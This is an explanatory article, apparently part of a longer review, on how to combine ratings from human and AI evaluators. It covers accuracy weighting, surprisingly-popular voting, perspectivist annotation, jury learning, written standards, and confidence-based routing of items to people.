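Weighting the evaluators by accuracy improved on equal votes by only one to three points, while accounting for the dependence between them added another seven or eight. For a panel of AI evaluators, then, knowing which ones tend to agree with each other was more useful than knowing which are more accurate. The toxicity figures are harder to interpret because the reference label for each comment was a vote by human annotators, and the sample was deliberately chosen to include many comments on which they had split.

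The fuller model also needs a lot of data. With six evaluators, it estimates 43 numbers, compared with 13 under independence, and the best results came from 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items per task. The FDA's warning still applies, since another model of the dependence might fit the data equally well and give different labels. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest starting with the independent model, looking for agreement it can't explain, and checking a more complex model on a small labelled set.

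### Asking raters what others will say

Economists have developed another approach, which also asks each rater to predict what share of the other raters will give each answer. It can sometimes identify the correct answer when only a minority of raters give it, which a weighted vote cannot do if the raters are equally accurate and so get equal positive weights.

In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that more people give than the group predicted. Suppose that 100 people rate a medical answer with one false sentence in it. Sixty miss the sentence and pass the answer, and 40 notice it and fail it:

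| | People | Average prediction of the share who will fail it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pass the answer | 60 | 15% |
| Fail the answer | 40 | 30% |
| Everyone | 100 | 21% |

Majority vote passes the answer, but the "surprisingly popular" rule fails it because 40% of raters chose "fail", nearly twice the predicted 21%. The raters who noticed the false sentence also realised that many others would miss it, while those who missed it had no reason to expect many failures.

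Prelec's earlier Bayesian truth serum (2004) uses the same idea to score each rater, and a company could use these scores to reward honest answers that nobody can check. The main part of the score is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares. In this example, raters who answered "fail" get ln(0.40/0.198), or about +0.70, and those who answered "pass" get about −0.27. A second part rewards accurate predictions, and the raters who answered "fail" score higher on that too.

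Both methods need raters who answer honestly, understand roughly how other people's ratings would be distributed if the response were good and if it were bad, and base their predictions partly on what they noticed themselves. The truth serum also needs many raters, because with only a few, one person's answer noticeably changes the shares used for scoring. Three people and an AI evaluator are too few, and running the same AI evaluator 100 times doesn't count as having 100 raters.

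The methods are also risky when people hold different standards, because they can't distinguish a minority with better information from one with different values. For example, 20 out of 100 raters might fail a harmless joke because they have unusually strict views. They know their views are unusual and predict that 20% of raters will fail it, while the other 80 predict 5%. The average prediction is 8%, below the actual 20%, so "fail" is surprisingly popular even though the strict raters noticed nothing that the others missed.

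A recent variant for AI models calculates from past answers how often one model gives an answer when another has given it, instead of asking for predictions. It uses these rates to judge whether an answer is surprisingly common. Balasubramanian and colleagues note that the variant has improved results in experiments, but object that the rates take a lot of data to estimate and may change with new kinds of items. They also object that the rates are useful in theory only if the models err independently given the correct label.

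### Does weighting give better rankings?

Many teams combine ratings to compare whole systems, so they may care less about the label of any one response. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Dawid–Skene method to this purpose. It estimates the probabilities with almost the same alternating steps, adding a correction that prevents extreme accuracy estimates for raters with few ratings. It then gives each response partial credit instead of its most probable label.

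In the earlier table, both people disagreed with the AI evaluator on 15 responses, where its rating had a 51% chance of being right. A method that picks the most probable label would follow the AI evaluator on all 15, but a tiny drop in its estimated accuracy would switch them all to the people's rating. If the AI evaluator had rated them all as fails, partial credit would count each as 0.49 of a pass, and the same drop would barely change that figure.

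Bonagiri and colleagues measure a method's success by how stable its ranking stays when they repeatedly remove some raters at random. On 960 responses by six older chatbots, which 65 people had rated in the MT-Bench study, the standard deviation of a chatbot's rank averaged 0.26 places under majority vote, 0.22 under Dawid–Skene and 0.20 under STABLEVAL. But with all the raters included, STABLEVAL and majority vote ranked the six chatbots in the same order. On two other datasets, where people agreed more, all three methods were perfectly stable. On a fourth, with only two raters and 39 responses, STABLEVAL was the least stable, probably because there was too little data to estimate how reliable the raters were.

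The paper also reports simulations in which the correct answers were known. When 40% of the simulated raters were adversarial, the squared error in the systems' scores was 0.0084 under majority vote, 0.0055 under STABLEVAL and 0.0035 under Dawid–Skene. With three ratings per response, however, STABLEVAL had a larger error than majority vote (0.0057 compared with 0.0048), so the results don't fully support the paper's claim that STABLEVAL consistently had less error. Dawid–Skene had the smallest error in every simulation. These results therefore give a team little reason to prefer STABLEVAL if it wants accurate scores, but some reason if it worries about rankings changing with the choice of raters.

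Neither this study nor the one by Balasubramanian and colleagues put people and AI evaluators in the same panel. Bonagiri and colleagues used only human and simulated raters. They suggest that their method would also work for AI evaluators, but acknowledge that it assumes raters are independent and may fail when they share training data. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* deals with AI evaluators that compare two answers at a time. It estimates the quality of each model together with how well each evaluator distinguishes better answers from worse ones, and warns that if the assumptions are wrong, more data can increase confidence in a wrong result.

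A mixed panel is especially exposed to that danger because AI ratings are cheap and teams tend to add more of them. In the example with two similar AI evaluators and one person, rating 100,000 responses instead of 100 would narrow the estimates to 98% for each AI evaluator and 75% for the person. The ranking would look very stable, but if the AI evaluators shared their mistakes, the most accurate rater would still have almost no influence on it.

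## When the human raters themselves hold different standards

Weighting raters by accuracy assumes that every response has one correct label. When people apply different but defensible standards, the method counts the smaller group's disagreements with the majority as mistakes.

Suppose ten people rate 100 comments that a tutoring chatbot wrote on children's essays. Six accept blunt criticism from a tutor and four don't, and everyone applies their own standard perfectly. They all agree on 80 comments. The other 20 are blunt, so six people pass them and four fail them. Measured against the majority vote, the six are 100% accurate and the four are 80% accurate. The Dawid–Skene method starts from these figures, so it gives the four less weight than an equal vote would. An AI evaluator that shares the majority's standard also scores 100%, while one that shares the minority's standard scores 80%.

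*Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) explains that such methods treat a rater's closeness to the group as a sign of knowledge. This is sensible when a question has one answer, but *NUTMEG* (2025) warns that standard models of rater quality can score good raters as poor when they disagree systematically. NUTMEG's method estimates separate labels for the majority and the minority, though some items may have too few minority raters to tell real disagreement from spam.

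Removing bad raters beforehand carries the same risk. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three spammer filters on fairly subjective tasks. Spammers often answered less randomly than honest raters, so the filters could remove people with minority opinions instead. The filters worked best when they removed very few people.

Tests of whether an AI evaluator can replace a person also favour the majority's standard. In simulations for *AltRA-Test*, an AI evaluator that followed the larger of two groups of raters usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. When the researchers pooled all the raters in a set of real safety ratings of chatbot conversations, four models passed, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. The other three, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed among Latinx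 raters. Those models may judge differently from that group, or its ratings may have been too inconsistent for any model to pass easily. Agreement among all the raters was only 0.20, the lowest level at which the researchers recommend using the test.

### What changes when different people do the rating

*Whose Gold?* compared groups of raters on two datasets in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers. In one, MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts rated each pair of answers. In the other, from the MT-Bench study, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts rated the same pairs. The main analysis used only the pairs on which each group was unanimous, to avoid having to break ties:

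| | MultiPref | MT-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pairs of answers | 2,885 | 246 |
| The groups gave different labels, including ties | 23.6% | 30.5% |
| The groups chose opposite winners | 9.2% | 8.5% |

These differences aren't all due to different standards. Suppose all the raters came from one population and each independently had an 82% chance of preferring the same answer. Two unanimous pairs would still choose opposite winners about 9% of the time. Chance variation is plausible here, because the two MultiPref experts who rated an item disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. To separate chance from different standards, a researcher would need to compare experts with other experts as well as with crowdworkers. Whatever the cause, the label on a single item depended heavily on who had rated it.

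Yet the experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models in each dataset in the same order. Averaging over thousands of comparisons cancelled most of the differences between the two groups, and most of the models were far enough apart that the remaining differences didn't change their order. Switching from experts to crowdworkers typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points. Two MultiPref models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places, but they happened to stay in the same order.

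A longer leaderboard packs more models into the same range of scores. The paper estimates a 28% chance that changing the raters would move at least one model on a leaderboard of six, rising to 86% for ten models and more than 99.9% for 20. These estimates assume that the models are evenly spaced and their win rates shift independently, and the paper could check them only on six models. Still, a stable ranking of six models is weak evidence that the choice of raters doesn't matter, and no evidence about the individual labels a company uses for training.

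The choice of raters also affects how good an AI evaluator looks. Three open-weight models agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The paper suggests that developers may have trained these models on crowdworkers' preferences, but this could not be tested. Researchers who report that an AI evaluator "agrees with humans" therefore need to specify which group of raters they mean.

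### What Rwandan clinicians saw and AI evaluators missed

Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared AI evaluators with a panel chosen to represent a local standard. Community health workers in Rwanda had written medical questions, and AI models and local clinicians had answered them. Six other Rwandan clinicians, all general practitioners with three to five years of experience, evaluated 524 of the responses in two groups. In each group, two members independently scored every response from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, and the third supervised. When the two scores on a criterion differed by more than one point, the scorers discussed them. The researchers removed 18 responses on which the scorers couldn't resolve their differences.

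Five AI evaluators scored the same responses. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching the clinicians on four of the 11 criteria. A "match" meant that its average score was very likely within 0.2 points of theirs, so it could still have disagreed with them about individual responses. On the criterion for bias by age, gender, race or social class, nearly every AI evaluator gave all the responses perfect scores, although the clinicians saw bias in some of them.

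Some of the overall gap was a difference in severity. GPT-5 scored lower than the clinicians on eight criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on eight. Both models lacked first-hand experience of Rwandan clinics, so a lack of local knowledge can't by itself explain why one was harsh and the other lenient. Combining evaluators partly cancels such differences. The best weighted combination matched the clinicians on five criteria, though the researchers had fitted its weights to the same human scores.

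Severity doesn't explain the result on demographic bias. Subtracting half a point from every perfect score might bring the average down to the clinicians', but it wouldn't show which responses were biased. Williams and colleagues think the clinicians' advantage came mainly from their knowledge of local medical practice. That is plausible, but the AI evaluators didn't fail in the same way on the criterion for understanding local context. Claude's average gap from the clinicians also grew by only 0.05 points when it judged responses in Kinyarwanda instead of English, so language doesn't explain much of the result either.

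The raters may also have understood the criterion differently. An AI evaluator might look for prejudiced statements, while a clinician might object to advice that assumes the patient can afford a long journey to hospital. The researchers could test this by adding the clinicians' reasons to the AI evaluators' prompt. If the evaluators then identified the same biased responses as the clinicians in a new set, they had mainly lacked an explanation of the standard, rather than the ability to apply it. Clinicians from another country could also rate the responses to show whether the standard is specific to Rwanda.

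We don't know whether the clinicians were right. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that an AI evaluator might disagree with them because it is closer to the truth. The clinicians also all came from one hospital and agreed on their scores through discussion, and the researchers kept no record of how the discussion changed those scores. The study does show that these AI evaluators couldn't replace this panel, which is enough reason not to rely on them alone to monitor demographic bias there.

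### Three ways to use a six-to-four split

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, argues that majority votes discard minority perspectives and that common measures of agreement reward teams for removing dissenters. The alternative, perspectivist rating, treats disagreement between people with different viewpoints as information to keep. A team can keep the whole distribution of ratings, report each group separately, or choose a panel to make the final judgment.

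Suppose that the ten raters of the tutoring chatbot are five teachers and five parents. All the teachers and one parent pass a blunt comment, and the other four parents fail it. Two AI evaluators each rate the comment many times. Evaluator A passes it 90% of the time and evaluator B passes it 20% of the time. Each evaluator's score is 1 minus the gap between its pass rate and the target:

| Standard | Label for training | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
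|---|---|---:|---:|
| Majority vote | Pass | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| All ten ratings kept | 60% pass | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Teachers only | 100% pass | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Parents only | 20% pass | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Panel of four parents and one teacher | Fail | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Evaluator A is far better by majority vote, slightly better on the full distribution, and far worse by the panel's verdict.

The choice also changes what the chatbot learns. Suppose all ten people would pass a gentler comment with the same advice. Under majority vote, both comments earn full reward, so training favours neither. If the reward is the share of people who pass a comment, the gentle one earns 1.0 and the blunt one earns 0.6, so training favours the gentle one. The panel's label penalises the blunt comment outright.

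Keeping the distribution of ratings lets a team postpone choosing a standard, which suits research on what people think. A website that must show or hide a comment still needs a threshold. The distribution also doesn't show who objected, and the team needs many ratings per response, stored individually. *Whose Gold?* couldn't use one large dataset because the dataset's creators had published only combined scores.

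Reporting results by group shows who disagrees, but averaging the groups together hides it again. In the example, both evaluators average 0.60 over teachers and parents, even though A suits the teachers and B suits the parents. Members of the same group can also disagree, as one parent did by passing the comment. Five parents are also too few for a reliable pass rate.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) used this kind of score to compare 23 open-weight models with groups of people who had rated texts for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness. The ratings were on five-point scales, and the score penalized larger disagreements more heavily. When the models weren't told whom to represent, they best matched White and college-educated raters, and they matched men and women equally well.

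Telling an AI evaluator to answer as a member of the missing group may not make up for that group's absence. Occhipinti and colleagues found that, in models trained to follow instructions, such prompts had little effect on average but moved the models closer to majority groups' ratings and further from minority groups', most strongly for offensiveness.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), however, challenges the assumption that models are always worse than people at estimating what a group thinks, because a human rater who guesses another group's views is also only estimating. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), an AI model's error rate was fairly even across groups on three datasets. The largest gap was between 0.38 for Black raters and 0.23 to 0.30 for other ethnic groups, and it wasn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple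 comparisons. So a team shouldn't assume that its AI evaluator misrepresents every minority, but it needs ratings from people in each group to find out.

### Choosing the panel openly

A majority vote already uses a panel, made up of whoever the company happened to recruit. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, propose choosing it deliberately. They used ratings of how toxic social media comments were, from 17,280 people who had also given details such as their gender, race and politics. The method has four steps:

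1. A model learns to predict how each of these people would rate a new comment.
2. The team decides who should fill the seats on a jury, for example six women and six men.
3. The program draws many juries that fit this description and predicts each juror's rating.
4. It returns the verdict of the median jury and shows how often other juries would have disagreed.

The jury's makeup can depend on the comment. For instance, a website could reserve more seats for women when a comment is about women. The program can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict, which shows how much the verdict depends on the choice of jurors.

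Raters' past ratings improved predictions of their individual ratings more than their groups did. On a scale from 0 to 4, a standard classifier missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. The error fell to 0.81 when the model used each rater's groups, and to 0.61 when it also learned from that rater's past ratings. For Black raters, using both reduced the error from 1.12 to 0.65.

The researchers asked online moderators to design juries and analysed 16 of them. The share of non-White people in these juries was 2.9 times that among the original raters, who were 74% White. On average, the juries' decisions differed from the standard classifier's in 13.6% of cases, mostly on comments that were more divisive than usual.

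That figure probably overstates the effect of the new juries, because the comparison also changed the model. The new model was better at predicting the average rating of the people who had actually rated a comment, so some decisions would have changed even with the original mix of raters. The changed decisions also aren't necessarily better. The jurors' ratings are only predictions of how real people would rate a comment they never saw, so a small panel of real people is a safer reference for testing an AI evaluator.

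### The case for one written standard

Some tasks need one rule, even if people disagree about it. A social media company can't treat the same post differently depending on which reviewer sees it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) uses the term prescriptive annotation for raters applying a written standard whether or not they agree with it, and descriptive annotation for raters giving their own view.

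Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. People who gave their personal opinion agreed 73.9% of the time, those given a short definition of hate speech agreed 72.5% of the time, and those given detailed guidelines agreed 93.7% of the time. Guidelines have to settle cases in detail, because people fill the gaps in a general principle with their own views.

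A written standard also lets people outside the company see what it has decided and argue against it, which is hard to do with a majority vote among anonymous raters. Röttger and colleagues warn against collecting annotations without first deciding whether they should represent the range of raters' views or apply one rule, because the resulting data does neither.

The case for a single standard is strongest when there is a legal duty. Suppose the law requires a school to act when a child's essay describes abuse. A tutoring chatbot that only corrects the spelling has failed, even if six out of ten raters would pass its response. Their ratings don't change the duty, though they may show that the rubric needs to explain it.

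Someone still has to choose the standard and interpret it. Röttger and colleagues note that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation, and that guidelines can exclude minority views if marginalised people have no part in writing them. High agreement among raters then shows only that they can follow the guidelines, which may still be unfair.

### Who can make the choice

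The ratings can't settle whose standard should count, so someone with authority over the question has to decide. Lawmakers and courts decide what the law requires, and medical bodies can set standards for clinical practice. A company can reasonably decide how formal its chatbot should sound. It has a weaker claim to decide alone what counts as an insult to a religious minority, or how much risk patients should accept, because other people bear most of the consequences.

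In those cases, the people affected should have a real say before the company sets the standard. Gordon and colleagues imagine the founder of a news-sharing site inviting its members to test different juries and agree on one. They also recommend publishing who sits on the jury, so that people can object to its composition. In the Rwandan study, a district hospital and the Rwanda Biomedical Centre, a national health agency, selected the clinicians to represent frontline care, which gave the choice of raters some outside authority. Patients might still have judged some criteria, such as demographic bias, differently.

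Consulting the people affected makes the choice of standard visible and gives people a way to challenge it. That is better than leaving the choice to a recruitment agency or an engineer who defaults to majority vote, since neither has special authority over it. Consultation doesn't remove the problem, though, because the people affected may disagree with one another and somebody has to decide whom to invite.

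Gordon and colleagues also warn that a company could use a jury to avoid blame for its decisions, and insist that the company remains responsible for them. The same applies to the tutoring chatbot. A school could consult parents and teachers, then adopt a policy on blunt criticism and name someone responsible for it. The company that built the chatbot could follow that policy, but it couldn't fairly claim that six of its ten raters had made the decision.

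## Deciding in advance which items go to people

Adjudication and weighting both start after people have rated the items, which is expensive if most ratings turn out to agree. Routing avoids much of that work by using a rule, set in advance, to decide whether each item's rating comes from the AI evaluator or from people. Usually, if the AI evaluator's confidence is above a chosen threshold, its rating stands and nobody reviews the item. Otherwise, people rate the item and their rating is used.

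### When routing improves the labels

Suppose that a share *r* of the items goes to people. On those items the AI evaluator is right with frequency *a* and people are right with frequency *h*. Compared with using the AI evaluator for everything, routing changes accuracy by

*r* × (*h* − *a*).

People have to rate more accurately than the AI evaluator on the items they receive. They can be less accurate than it on the other items, because nobody uses their ratings there.

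The audit of the invented example put the AI evaluator's accuracy at about 92%. Take the audit's estimates as exact, and suppose that the evaluator is unsure about 150 of the 1,000 responses. These include 60 of the 80 that it and the human dispute, and the human is right on 36 of the 60:

| | Responses | Right with the AI evaluator alone | Right with routing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Disputed, AI evaluator unsure | 60 | 24 | 36 |
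| Disputed, AI evaluator confident | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Agreed | 920 | 878 | 878 |
| Total | 1,000 | 918 | 930 |

The human rates 150 responses instead of 1,000, and accuracy rises from 91.8% to 93.0%. Routing can change a label only where the two raters disagree, so 90 of the human's 150 ratings make no difference, but the team can't know beforehand which 90. The two raters agree on the wrong label for 42 responses, so even a perfect routing rule could get only 958 of the 1,000 right.

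### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

Jain and colleagues tested routing on 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers to real users. For their AI evaluator, they trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to split a sentence into claims, search the web and quote evidence before giving a rating. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common rating. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this rating, which is between 0.5 and 1 because there were two possible ratings. Separately, 475 crowdworkers rated the same sentences, giving about five usable ratings per sentence.

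With a threshold of 0.62, 280 sentences went to people. The first row of this table follows from the other two, which the paper reports:

| AI evaluator's confidence | Sentences | AI evaluator right | Human majority right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| 0.62 or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All sentences | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

People were also less accurate on the 280 sentences than on the rest, but only by about 11 points, compared with about 32 for the AI evaluator. They got about 30 more of these sentences right than the AI evaluator did, so using their answers here raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points to 89.3%, higher than either could reach alone. An appendix reports the human majority's accuracy on the full set as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, but both figures are below the AI evaluator's.

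The gain may be slightly overstated because the researchers chose 0.62 after seeing which thresholds worked best on these same sentences, as they acknowledge. The exact value doesn't seem to matter much, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI evaluator alone. When people rated the sentences again later, the 0.62 threshold gave 90.3%, but this was only a partial check because the sentences and the AI ratings hadn't changed.

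The figures also depend on the reference labels. Three other raters, trained in fact-checking, judged each sentence, and the majority judgment became its label. The researchers reviewed some of these labels and found them very accurate. A team without such labels can't tell whether its own people would beat its AI evaluator on the low-confidence items. It needs careful labels for only a random sample of the items that people would receive, because the condition for a gain concerns only those items.

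### What to show the people who get the hard items

An AI evaluator that is unsure of its rating may still have found a useful source. Jain and colleagues therefore tested nine ways of showing people its work, alongside a group that got no help. About 72 people took part in each of the ten groups. These are the accuracies of individual raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences:

| What raters saw | All 280 | AI evaluator was right | AI evaluator was wrong |
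|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and judgements | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure isn't in the paper but follows from the others. Raters who saw the AI evaluator's reasoning and judgements followed them, so they did much better when it was right and much worse when it was wrong, which is called over-reliance. The same thing happened when raters saw its judgement with a confidence score but no reasoning. Raters who saw only the judgement also seemed to do worse when the AI evaluator was wrong, but that difference could have been due to chance.

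Search results with quoted evidence were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. People could use a good source without adopting the AI evaluator's conclusion. Search results without the quotes (68.7%) and a debate in which the AI evaluator argued for both ratings (64.9%) made almost no difference. The debate was about twice as long as the next longest form of help, so many raters may have ignored it.

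Paying for accuracy didn't stop raters from relying too much on the AI evaluator. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Those who saw the evaluator's reasoning and judgements still did significantly worse on the sentences it had got wrong. All the forms of help also made raters slower, so a team that uses one pays for more of their time.

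The researchers then collected more ratings from people who saw only search results and evidence. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and total accuracy after routing rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of that gain may come from practice rather than the evidence, because this round was open to people who had taken part before, while the 89.3% came from the first round.

A later round makes practice look like a large part of the explanation. By then the raters were better at the task, and individuals working without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, compared with 75.1% in the first round. Routing to them gave these totals:

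| What practised raters saw | Total after routing |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 90.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgements | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, judgements and confidence | 88.9% |

Showing evidence now had almost no benefit, and the fullest display lowered individual accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Routing still helped, because even practised raters were less accurate than the AI evaluator overall but more accurate on those sentences.

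This is a reason for teams that use routing to keep testing the help they give raters. A display that helps new crowdworkers may mislead them six months later, and the team won't notice unless some raters keep working without it.

### Setting a threshold that guarantees agreement

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold with the best results. A team might instead want to guarantee that the ratings it accepts from the AI evaluator will match people's at least 90% of the time. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to set a threshold that provides such a guarantee. Their AI evaluators chose the better of two answers, and the target was agreement with the human majority.

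1. The team draws a random sample of items, collects human labels for them, and runs the AI evaluator on the same items. Jung and colleagues mostly used 500.
2. It starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how often the AI evaluator disagrees with people on the items above it.
3. It calculates how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be, given the size of the sample.
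4. If even that pessimistic figure is within the limit, it tries a slightly lower threshold. It stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed.

Suppose the limit is 10% disagreement and the team accepts a 10% risk that an unlucky sample will mislead it. At a threshold of 0.9, the AI evaluator disagrees with people on 12 of 200 items, or 6%. The pessimistic figure is about 8.8%, so 0.9 passes. At 0.8, the evaluator disagrees on 27 of 300 items, or 9%, but the pessimistic figure is about 11.5%, above the limit, so the team stays at 0.9.

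The extra caution matters. In 1,000 random splits of a dataset of summaries, this method met a 90% target 90.8% of the time, close to its guaranteed rate. When the researchers instead chose a threshold for GPT-4 just because its observed agreement was high enough, they met the target in only 47.5% of the splits. This is expected, because a threshold that only just passes on the sample is about as likely to fall below the target as above it.

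A strict target leaves more work for people. In the summary test, Jung and colleagues tried cheap models first and passed difficult pairs to stronger ones, but even the strongest left some unrated. The models rated 55.7% of the pairs, so people would have had to rate the other 44%. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, raising the target from 80% to 85% agreement increased the share left for people from about 22% to 39%.

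How much work is left also depends on how well the confidence score predicts agreement. GPT-4 was overconfident when the researchers asked it how sure it was. They got a more accurate confidence score by prompting it five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's choices, and measuring how consistent its answers were. On one benchmark, this cut the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from about 0.22 to 0.10.

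The guarantee covers agreement with people, not correctness, and it applies only to the average across accepted items. If four-fifths of the accepted items are everyday questions with 90% agreement and the rest are medical questions with 65%, the average is 85%, and a team with that target would not notice the low agreement on medical questions. A separate threshold for medical questions would prevent this, but would need its own sample of human labels.

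Finally, the sample has to resemble the items that the team will rate later. Jung and colleagues tested this by setting thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The targets still held in more than 90% of runs, and the models declined only slightly more pairs. But all the answers came from the same dataset, so this is weaker evidence that the thresholds will work for future chatbots.

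The items left for people also tended to be harder for people to agree on. When Jung and colleagues collected several human ratings per pair, an average of 90.2% of raters chose the majority's answer on pairs that the models judged, compared with 81.5% on pairs that the models declined. A single person's rating is therefore less reliable on the items that routing sends to people. Collecting several ratings per item would help, but where people remain split, the item may have no single correct rating.

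### Testing the same idea with a stronger AI evaluator

The second rater can also be another model. *JEV-as-a-Judge* tested this with Jev, the decision model that Rao and Callison-Burch studied. Jev's answer stood if the probability Jev assigned to it reached the threshold. Otherwise, GPT-6 Astra judged the item without seeing Jev's answer, taking the role that people have in the DeepMind study. The purpose was to save money, since Jev cost about $0.04 per 1,000 judgements and GPT-6 about $12.

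The researchers fixed a threshold of 0.9 using 96 pairs of answers and then tested it on 1,610 others. Jev passed 31.5% of the pairs to GPT-6. The two models together were right on 93.4% of the pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. Jev passed on a quarter of the pairs involving ordinary preferences between answers, but 65% of those from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

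Setting one threshold for both kinds of task was risky. When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-6 as the second rater, the threshold chosen from the 96 pairs was 0.7. This worked on the ordinary preferences but lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench, which had supplied only 32 of the 96 pairs. In simulations with GPT-6, choosing the threshold by observed accuracy lost more than the permitted two points in 40–50% of cases. Using a pessimistic estimate instead, much as Jung and colleagues do, cut this to about 5% with roughly 100 labels. Setting the threshold separately for each benchmark cut it to under 1%.

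The researchers then tried the cautious procedure on two new sets of difficult questions. Jev alone was right on 76.1% of the pairs, and GPT-6 on 90.2%. The combination matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the cost. If the second rater had been a person, people would still have had to judge most of the pairs. When the first rater is weak, routing can protect accuracy but can't save much money or human work.

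These accuracies depend on the benchmarks' labels, so the researchers had people review the contested labels. From a subset of 990 items, they took all 163 on which Jev's or GPT-6's answer differed from the label, and added 20 on which both answers matched it. A team member judged these items without seeing the labels or the models' answers. Claude Fable 5.1 also judged them, and one of the authors made the final decision where the two judgments differed.

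On the 108 items where only one of the two models matched the label, the reviewers sided with GPT-6 on 82 and with Jev on 8, and found no clear answer on 18. This supports sending Jev's uncertain items to GPT-6. The reviewers also found many bad labels. In a set of questions about supplied evidence, both models disagreed with the labels on the same 26 answers, and the reviewers decided that the models were right on 24. A team that set its threshold with such labels would have people review items that its AI evaluator had already judged correctly.

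With the reviewers' corrections, Jev's accuracy on the 240 answers in that set rose from 87.5% to 95.8% and GPT-6's from 86.7% to 98.3%. The corrected figures are probably too high, because the reviewers checked only six answers that both models had apparently got right. *JEV-as-a-Judge* treats them as a test of how much the labels matter, not as new accuracies. The reviewers were also members of the research team, and the researchers used Claude in place of the second person their plan had called for.

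### Routing labels for training

When a company collects ratings to train a model, it wants the labels that produce the best model, which aren't necessarily the most accurate labels it can get for the money. Correcting an AI evaluator's mistake may barely improve the model if the training data already contains hundreds of similar examples.

*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2024) proposed HyPER, an early routing method that decides which pairs of answers should get a human label and which an AI one. The labels are used to train a reward model, which learns to score answers the way raters would. Developers use its scores to train chatbots. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), HyPER predicts how well a reward model would perform after learning from different mixtures of human and AI labels, and uses the predictions to choose a mixture. The HyPER experiments tested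 the reward models and used them to pick the best of several responses, but did not establish whether a chatbot trained with the chosen labels would also improve.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* assigns a limited number of human labels to selected comparisons, uses AI labels for the rest, and trains a model on both. It evaluates the allocation by how accurately the labels represent several personas with different preferences. This measure matters when people hold different standards, because an AI evaluator can be confident about what most people prefer but wrong about what a minority prefers. If only low-confidence comparisons went to people, no one would ask the minority about these cases.

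In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) divide the budget differently, between paying people to supply correct labels and paying them to compare outputs that an AI model has already produced. They offer a method for finding the best split when the aim is a precise statistical estimate, such as an average over the whole dataset. The method still needs ground truth, which part of the budget pays for.

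Human labels can also improve AI labels on similar pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline that finds human-labelled pairs similar to each new pair and puts them in the prompt as examples. Several language models then label the new pair, and the pipeline combines their answers. The developers keep human and AI labels in separate sets, and after each round they check the results against another human-labelled set.

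That last check is important because the model learns to repeat confident mistakes in the labels. *JEV-as-a-Judge* tested a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which chose the better answer in 87.3% of pairs written in the same style, but in only 70.6% of pairs where the worse answer was written more elaborately. The test doesn't show whether the AI labels caused this weakness, and style can sway people too.

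### Confident errors never reach a person

Routing by confidence relies on an AI evaluator having low confidence when it is wrong. In the DeepMind study, the AI evaluator made about 236 errors, and more than half of them (about 125) never reached a person because they were on sentences above the confidence threshold. Even if people had judged all 280 sentences sent to them perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only about 93.5%.

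Confident errors are much more common on some kinds of item. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, Jev was wrong on 1.5% of the pairs it accepted when the better answer was more elaborately written, but on 7.9% when the worse answer was. It did worst on general chatbot responses with no reference text to check them against, where it matched the human labels only 53.5% of the time, close to guessing, with an average confidence of 0.91. Its confidence on these responses was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong, so no threshold could have separated its correct judgments from its errors.

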